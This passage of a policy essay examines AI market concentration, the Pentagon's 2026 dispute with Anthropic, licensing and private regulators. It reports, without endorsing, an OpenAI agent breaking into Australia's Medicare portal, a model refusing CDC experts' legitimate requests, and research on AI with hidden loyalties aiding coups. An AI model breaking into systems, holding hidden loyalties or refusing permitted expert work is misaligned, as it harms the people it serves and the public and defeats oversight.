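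### Testing for a bottleneck

Suppose a supplier cuts off a customer without warning. The customer loses *D* dollars for each of the *T* days it needs to get a replacement working, and pays *S* dollars for the work of switching. Ignoring any lasting loss from a worse replacement, the total is

*S* + *DT*

The most a customer would concede to keep the service is about what it would lose if the supplier cut it off. A small software firm that takes two days to switch, loses $3,000 a day in the meantime and spends $5,000 on the change would lose $11,000 in total. A hospital might need 180 days to check a new model for medical errors, lose $20,000 a day in the meantime and spend $1 million on the change, for a total of $4.6 million. The loss depends on how much notice the supplier gives, but not on the supplier's market share. With 180 days' notice, the hospital could test a replacement while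 the old model was still running, and would spend only the $1 million.

The Pentagon discovered a bottleneck of this kind in January 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the operation had used its model, Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, feared that the military could lose the software during an operation. He was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

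Claude was then the only AI model approved for classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the military also used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified networks. Claude was therefore a bottleneck on classified networks but fairly easy to replace on unclassified ones.

Security rules helped to create this bottleneck. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to be cleared to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This is a small example of how an approval requirement can help make a customer dependent on one supplier. Michael also said that other AI companies had pursued such customers less aggressively, so the vetting wasn't the only cause.

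Officials and contractors disagreed about how long replacing Claude would take. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing a different model takes minutes, but that technicians must also disconnect Claude from other software piece by piece, and staff must learn where the new model tends to make mistakes. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected to wait three months or longer for an equally powerful tool. A contractor quoted by Air Force Times (2026) thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. MeriTalk reported that Michael was confident of a smooth transition because the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models.

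*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would probably finish the move about seven months after the order to remove Claude. In the early weeks, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and Palantir faced rebuilding parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, but only temporarily. A hospital might take longer to switch, because it can't speed up its regulator's approvals as the Pentagon can speed up its own.

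### Chips, cloud, models and applications

An AI service depends on several layers of suppliers, and a customer may be able to switch easily at one layer but not at another. The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the Pentagon's seven months.

| Layer | Hospital | Small software firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys few, so a shortage mostly means higher prices | The same | Can buy its own, but from few suppliers |
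| Cloud | Months, because patient records must move safely | Days or weeks | Months or years for classified work |
| Model | Minutes to install, months to check | Hours or days | About seven months for the Pentagon |
| Application | A year or more if it is part of the records system | Usually writes its own | Months if contractors must rebuild it |

The tightest bottleneck is in chipmaking, where one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Losing a chip supplier affects customers slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep working, while a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. If two rival models run on the same cloud, having contracts for both doesn't protect a customer from being cut off by that cloud company.

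A developer's power over a model depends on where the model runs. If customers reach it over the internet, the developer can refuse them at any time. The California court found that Anthropic could not alter Claude, shut it down, or see what users typed on the Pentagon's classified systems. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a different concern, that the developer still has power over upgrades, because the military needs new versions and the developer shapes each one in training.

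For a hospital, the software vendor may matter more than the model's developer. If a note-taking assistant is built into the records system, the vendor chooses the model and can replace it overnight, while the hospital would have to replace the whole system to change vendors. A small software firm has more freedom to choose a model because it writes its own application.

Quirke and colleagues propose a way to make switching between models routine. Independent "judge" models would rate many models on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and a "router" would send each question to a suitable one. If a developer withdrew its model, the router could send the work elsewhere. They compare this to constitutional checks and balances, but the operator of a popular router would control a new bottleneck, deciding which developers received work.

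### The democratic argument

The political version of the claim about concentration has four premises.

1. Essential services come to depend on a few models.
2. The models' owners decide who may use them and for what.
3. Voters can't remove the owners.
4. Regulation that bars alternatives also stops customers from leaving.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Customers mainly have exit and citizens voice. The fear is that people who depend on a protected AI company would have neither.

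The Pentagon's experience supports the first premise, but the Pentagon is only one customer. Most hospitals and courts could still work without AI, though this becomes less true each year. Even a service that can't work without AI may be able to switch companies, so the premise is true only where switching is slow or costly.

There is good evidence that owners' choices can constrain public bodies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had chosen its settings for the general public, and they led it to refuse some requests from the agency's disease experts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

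Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, doubt that electing people who will regulate AI companies gives voters enough control over them when the companies are so rich. They describe how officials in Saline township, Michigan, a community of 3,000, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township agreed to a settlement that let the project go ahead. In a New York congressional primary, political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the debate over AI safety.

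Schneier and Sanders suspect that both companies profit from the idea that their products are overwhelmingly powerful. Even so, voters are probably better off when rival companies fund opposing candidates than when one company can fund both. Schneier and Sanders also want states to regulate AI and governments to tax AI computing, which complicates the case against regulation because fear of concentrated corporate power can be a reason to favour stricter rules.

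Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the rule. A licence that reduces the number of developers from four to three still leaves a dissatisfied hospital two others to try. A ban on open-weight models could do more damage, because a copy on the hospital's own servers is the one alternative that no supplier can withdraw. Howard's 2023 argument for openness applies most strongly to such a ban.

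### Inspecting and binding a few companies

Voters can control a company even if its customers can't leave. Few households can choose their water supplier, yet in many countries public authorities set its prices and standards. It is also easier to watch a few companies than many, as Altman told the Senate. A regulator with 100 inspectors can send 25 to each developer if there are four, but only 10 if there are ten.

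A law can also protect people from products that others buy, which markets can't do. A person who dislikes a developer's surveillance tools can refuse to buy them, but the police may still use them on that person. Only a rule that binds the police or the developer prevents this, and more competition among developers might make the tools cheaper.

This reply assumes that someone independent does the inspecting. Amodei compared the outside evaluators in his September plan to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

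Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying about $400,000. He expects that evaluators who earned a fifth of that would soon apply to work for the company, and that those who earned as much would probably need money from its investors. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. The pay gap is just as much a problem for government inspectors, who also earn far less than AI engineers. State enforcement would give them authority, but it wouldn't stop them from leaving for the companies they inspect.

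Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, thinks the White House Accord turned self-regulation into state policy. Under the accord, no public authority receives the auditors' reports. He also describes a private standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning since July, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. The government benefits much less from having only four developers to watch if those developers choose what it learns.

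### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments pose a separate danger because they can use their power over developers for their own purposes. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated the second.

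On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Within a week the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, although the dispute was about military contracts.

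Anthropic challenged its designations as a supply chain risk in two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The court struck down the first designation but noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation. It also held that a company could be a supply chain risk even if its intentions were good.

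In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the government's case that a supplier essential to the military should not keep control over lawful uses. The democratic argument supports this, because if unelected owners shouldn't set the terms for public services, they shouldn't set them for the army either. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

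Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would know it too could receive the label if it refused the Pentagon's demands. Although having several suppliers protects a customer when one of them changes its terms, it doesn't protect the public when the government puts the same pressure on all of them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

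Competition also made Anthropic's refusal less effective. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after staff and the public protested. By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, its refusal might have kept the Pentagon from these uses for much longer. More competition reduces a company's power over the state, but it also helps the state find a company that will agree.

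### What a licence would add

The government put this pressure on Anthropic without any licensing law. Its main leverage came from its own purchases and those of its contractors. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The company's revenue still kept growing rapidly.

Requiring a licence to sell models would put all of that revenue at risk. At July's annual rate of $65 billion, a 30-day suspension would cost Anthropic about $5.3 billion. A startup with one model and little money might not survive a suspension that long. Officials might never need to suspend a licence, because a private warning could be enough and would leave little for a court to review. Courts can also be slow. The appeals court refused in April to pause the designation while it considered the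 case, and ruled more than six months after the designation took effect.

Officials could use the same leverage to influence what models say. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many need a security assessment before they reach the public. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. A licensing agency with vague powers could impose a similar standard on the models everyone else uses, though American developers could challenge it as a restriction on speech.

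Frontier AI companies might hesitate to sue an agency that had to approve their next model. Anthropic did sue the Department of War, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and from several technology trade associations. A closely allied government and industry would check each other less, because companies would have a reason to overlook officials' abuses and officials would have a reason to protect companies that cooperated.

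*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most extreme abuse, an illegal seizure of power. Anyone attempting this has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The paper argues that AI capable of replacing those people could remove this protection. It warns of AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and powerful capabilities that only a handful of people can use.

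Regulation could increase or reduce these dangers. A mandatory audit might find a hidden loyalty that a developer's own staff had missed or concealed. But a rule that left only one or two developers would make exclusive access more likely, and a licensing agency would offer little protection against a president who controlled it. Auditors who also report to the legislature or a court would be harder for one leader to silence.

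### Countries without a frontier developer

Unlike Americans, Australians can't vote for the officials who regulate OpenAI and Anthropic. Görgen reports that one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. The company learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. He objects that the rest of the world is absent from the meetings that decide who has authority over these models. A strict American licence might protect Australians from some accidents, but it would give them no say over its terms.

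A decision in Washington can also cut off a foreign government's access to a service. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

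European countries have also begun to build alternatives in AI. The French developer Mistral gives customers a supplier outside the United States, although it uses Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with public training data. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At the rental price given earlier, that much computing would cost roughly $9 million, which even a small country can afford.

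A model of that size can't match the frontier, but as a fallback it would give the hospital some bargaining power even if the hospital never used it. If the fallback could immediately do 70 percent of the lost model's work, the hospital's daily loss would fall from $20,000 to $6,000, and the most the hospital would concede to its supplier would fall from $4.6 million to about $2.1 million.

Rules on training could close off this option. Apertus was trained with fewer operations than the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the AI Act's strictest duties don't apply to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would set a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would stop a country from training another model like it. Countries without their own models would then depend on existing models and on whoever controlled access to them.

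Schneier and Sanders want to go further and create "Public AI", developed under public control for public benefit. Public ownership would remove the profit motive but bring back the danger of state power, because a ministry that ran the model could shape its answers about the government. Publishing the weights would limit that danger, since universities and newspapers could keep earlier versions and compare their answers with the current model's.

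## Designing safety rules that let new developers in

How much a safety rule keeps newcomers out depends on whom it covers, who carries out the tests and how long a finished model has to wait before release. Legislators can change all three, but most changes that help newcomers also reduce safety somewhat.

### Choosing whom a rule covers

The table applies four possible thresholds to four hypothetical developers. The newcomer has found a cheap way to train a model as capable as the incumbent's. The fine-tuning firm sells software to biologists and has further trained the open-weight laboratory's model on data about viruses.

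| Threshold | Incumbent | Newcomer | Open-weight laboratory | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Covered (3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) | Exempt (5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) | Covered (1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) | Covered only if the original model's training counts |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered ($40 billion) | Exempt ($20 million) | Exempt ($100 million) | Covered ($600 million) |
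| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered ($20 billion) | Exempt ($300 million) | Covered ($1.2 billion) | Exempt ($50 million) |
| Model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered only if testers first remove its safeguards | Covered |

Only the last threshold covers the newcomer, whose model is as dangerous as the incumbent's. A developer can calculate computing power before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger when methods improve quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's SB 1047. A revenue threshold best spares small companies the fixed cost of compliance, but sales have little to do with a model's capabilities.

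A capability threshold would cover a dangerous model however little it cost to train. But newcomers must pay for a test to learn whether the law applies to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. Some have access to a model and others don't, and the testers compare their success. If the test needs 200 volunteers at $5,000 each, it costs $1 million. Half of the volunteers work without the model, so a public body could run that half once and share the results, cutting each newcomer's bill to $500,000.

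Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. The tests may not be good enough either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, judged that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governance plans give them. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues more narrowly that developers justify releases partly by showing that a model can't do certain things, and that few tests are still hard enough to show this.

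In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a cheaper measure called pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A newcomer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning could stay within the limit and still have a very capable model.

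Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. At the new pace, the leading developers would take about two years to reach a threshold that would have taken them four at the old pace. Small developers would reach it later, and a rule written for the frontier would then apply to ordinary products.

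### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating companies. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the statute would cover a heavily funded startup whose revenue is too low to meet a revenue threshold.

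They argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. Hundreds of small models working together might do what none could do alone. A company might also use a dangerous system internally without releasing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* fits this view, since it proposes measuring companies by how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

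Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used model is more like a bank account than a medicine, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it. Officials can approve a medicine as a product because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a mistake inside one can make a safe account risky overnight. Regular reports from the AI company would also end arguments over whether a small update counts as a new model.

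A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting into several companies that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few developers work at the frontier that a split would be obvious.

They have a weaker answer for the newcomer in the table, which spends $300 million and has a dangerous model. They concede that regulating the largest spenders would not be enough if many companies trailing the frontier could build such models. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, along with heavy investment in protecting infrastructure from misuse.

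A $1 billion threshold also wouldn't protect a serious challenger for long, because a company trying to compete at the frontier may plan to spend that much before it has any customers.

A reasonable compromise would put continuing duties on the developers that spend the most. Any other developer that trains a model with more than, say, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would get a short, free government test for the worst dangers, and would take on continuing duties only if the model failed. The drawback is that a short test could miss a danger that a full investigation would find.

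### Registration and competing private regulators

The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national registry of frontier models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, its model's size and training data, the tests it had run and the risks it knew of. The model would not have to pass any test, so registration would avoid the delay of licensing. Officials would also learn about the technology from these disclosures and depend less on the leading companies' advice.

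New York and Illinois already register companies, but Hadfield proposes registering models and penalising businesses that buy access to unregistered ones. Foreign developers would have to register their models before selling access to American businesses. Officials could stop a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration. That power would threaten a newcomer with only one model almost as much as the power to revoke a licence, so the statute should list the grounds for suspension and provide a fast appeal.

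Hadfield's more ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set a required outcome, such as that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators, which would design tests for that outcome and compete for developers' business. A developer in good standing with any of these regulators would have met its legal duty. FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, is also a private regulator supervised by the government, but it has no competitors.

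With private regulators, newcomers could avoid depending on a single agency's queue and method. A private regulator might specialise in unusual models that would fail an official test designed around the incumbents' technology.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a frontier developer pays its regulator $50 million a year, and the regulator's licence is worth $300 million to its owners. If the government has a 10 percent chance of catching a regulator that wins the client by being lenient and revoking its licence, the expected loss is $30 million, less than the fee, so leniency is profitable. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is $60 million, more than the fee.

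Hadfield relies on this threat because a regulator that lost its licence would lose every customer. The government could suspend one regulator if others remained, but four frontier developers might support only two, and suspending one would leave a monopoly. Failures are also hard to see. A government can count crashes involving driverless cars, but it can't wait for a biological attack to learn that a test was too easy. Critics cited by Trout found cases in which insurers, who face similar temptations, underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking, although other insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research.

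An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who checked factories' pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

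Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield wants. A developer could instead choose one private regulator to work with throughout the year, and a lottery could pick a different one for the final test.

Testers also need to be free to report what they find. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. A law could let developers redact the public report as long as the government received the full one.

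### Free tests, deadlines and published standards

Governments could pay for small developers' tests. Similarly, under American drug law, a company with fewer than 500 employees can usually avoid the fee of more than $4 million for its first application. Free testing helps a newcomer with little cash, but it doesn't reduce delays and could lengthen them. If an agency could test 20 models a year and received 100 requests, it would have to choose which ones to delay.

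With a 30-day deadline for the agency's decision, the startup described earlier, which spends $100 million a month, would lose $100 million while waiting instead of the $600 million it would lose over six months. The statute must specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Automatic approval protects newcomers but gives developers a reason to submit confusing paperwork late. If applications are refused automatically instead, the public is protected, but the deadline is almost worthless. A sensible compromise is to let a judge grant one short extension if the agency can name the danger it is still investigating.

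Officials may make mistakes when they hurry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

If the agency refuses a model, it should give the developer full reasons and publish a summary without dangerous details, so that the developer can correct the fault and other newcomers can avoid it. Published standards also make approval easier to predict. In the earlier example of a developer that needs $2 billion, raising the chance of a licence from 60 to 80 percent would lift the project's expected value to $2.4 billion, enough to justify the investment.

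The drawback of publishing the test is that developers may train models to pass it. Schools deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret, and a safety agency could do the same. The agency's standard should state the result developers must show and accept any reliable method of showing it.

### Access to computing, data and customers

Public computing programmes lower costs for new developers without loosening safety rules. So far they have helped smaller developers more than companies trying to compete at the frontier. In an EU competition, the Latvian company Tilde won 2 million chip-hours on a supercomputer in Finland and used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. An American pilot programme that began in January 2024 has mostly served academic researchers.

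Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the larger public machines, has 5,448 advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it would take about 53 days to train a model using 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about 17 months to train one using 10<sup>26</sup>. A government that wanted to support a frontier challenger would have to give it an entire machine of this size or build a much bigger one. The government could reasonably require safety tests in return for the computing time.

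Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach* that competition rules set in advance would work better for AI than lawsuits brought after the harm. One such rule might require cloud companies to rent chips to rival developers on the same terms as to their own AI divisions. That rule would address a cause of concentration that exists whatever the safety law requires.

Newcomers also need customers who can leave their current supplier. Interoperability, the ability of products to work together, is already common for simple uses of AI because many developers accept requests in OpenAI's format. Data portability, the right to take one's records elsewhere, matters more to a business with years of stored instructions and test results. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch since September 2025 and bans switching charges from January 2027, so it is too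 early to measure the law's full effect.

Older evidence suggests that easier switching can strengthen competition. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T accepted lower margins on toll-free service when American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their toll-free numbers after changing telephone companies. But easier switching also creates a safety risk, because a user blocked by one developer can move just as quickly to a less careful one.

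### Conditions on an antitrust exemption

If Congress lets developers cooperate on safety, it can write the exemption so that a cartel would find it hard to use.

| Condition | How it hinders a cartel | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted topics | Talk of prices or customers stays illegal | A new danger may not be on the list |
| An official chairs each meeting | Companies can't easily strike side deals | Urgent meetings take longer to arrange |
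| A full record goes to the competition authorities | Investigators have evidence | People may speak less frankly |
| Any qualified developer may join | The leaders can't exclude a challenger | More people learn dangerous secrets |
| The exemption expires unless Congress renews it | A temporary pause can't become permanent | Protection may lapse during a crisis |

Most of these conditions have a precedent in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) mentions as a subject for future work. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defence. Officials chair the meetings held to draw up an agreement and keep a transcript of them. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The government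 used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

Felstead also suggests amending the 1984 law on joint research to protect a pause in development, provided that a narrowly defined danger triggers the pause and the process is transparent, reviewable and limited in time. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would let the Justice Department and the FTC seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct even if the exemption covered that conduct.

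The agencies could also restore the "safety zones" in the guidelines they withdrew in 2024, which would help newcomers in particular. Under these zones, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members held no more than 20 percent of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead thinks such limits would probably not help frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have used the market-share test together, but two small challengers could have used it to share the cost of safety research.

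Competition authorities should examine safety rules as well as private agreements. South Korean ministries already have to consult the competition authority before adopting rules that restrict competition. The United States could similarly require the FTC to publish an estimate of how many developers a proposed AI rule would exclude. The FTC should not be able to veto the rule, because its staff are not experts on biological weapons.

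### Protecting the regulator

An agency needs funding that neither the companies nor politicians can easily withdraw. A levy of 0.05 percent on AI revenue above $500 million would raise about $32 million a year from Anthropic and $20 million from OpenAI at July's revenue rates, and nothing from a startup. That would pay for about 100 inspectors at a total cost of $500,000 each, which would narrow the pay gap that Karpf worries about. But an agency that depended on this levy would lose income whenever it slowed the leaders' growth. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the budget several years ahead and using the levy only to repay the Treasury.

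Limits on changing jobs would reduce inspectors' temptation to please a future employer. American law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they supervised. An AI agency could adopt the same limit for its inspectors and pay them during that year. A ban on hiring anyone from industry would go too far, since few other people know how to manage a large training run. Recruits from industry could instead sell their shares and stay away from cases involving their former employer.

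Political pressure may matter as much as company money. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that competition to develop AI can shift the priorities of a public body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and lead large providers to create standards that everyone else must follow. Though only one person's opinion, this is a good reason to give a testing agency a fixed legal mandate and the staff to design its own tests.

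### Approval before release, revised

A hypothetical law requires developers to get approval before releasing any model above a compute threshold. In its first version, approval takes six months, incumbents may keep selling their existing models, and the leading companies write the tests.

Premises 1 and 2 hold because the incumbents have income during the wait and the startup doesn't. In the earlier example, the delay costs each developer $2 billion, which reduces the number of firms from four to three, so premise 3 holds too. Premise 4 becomes somewhat more likely because three firms can sustain a cartel more easily than four.

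A 30-day deadline isn't enough to keep the fourth firm in business. If the cost of delay is proportional to its length, a 30-day delay costs each firm about $330 million, and the fourth firm has only $100 million to spare. It would survive if official approval made customers trust the models enough to raise demand by about 6 percent.

It would be better to test the model while the developer is still finishing it, leaving only a week of checks at the end. A week costs about $77 million, and the fourth firm stays in business. Free testing would save that firm a fee, but it would change the number of firms only if paying the fee would have put that firm out of business.

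| Premise | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Higher cost or risk of entry | Yes, the startup spends $600 million waiting | Slightly, it spends about $23 million |
| 2. A heavier burden on newcomers | Yes, old models escape the test | Less, if old models must pass it too |
| 3. Fewer firms | Yes, three instead of four | No, if the fourth can spare $77 million |
| 4. Less competition among survivors | More likely | About as likely as without the rule |

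For the last row, the agency should publish its decisions and reasons but keep applications secret until it decides. If it announced every application, each developer would know when its rivals planned to release their next models and could safely slow down.

The revised rule gives up some safety because most of the testing happens before the model is finished. A week is too short to repeat a trial with 200 volunteers. If the last stage of training changed the model's knowledge of biology, the agency would need more time, but in this example the fourth developer could afford only about two more days.
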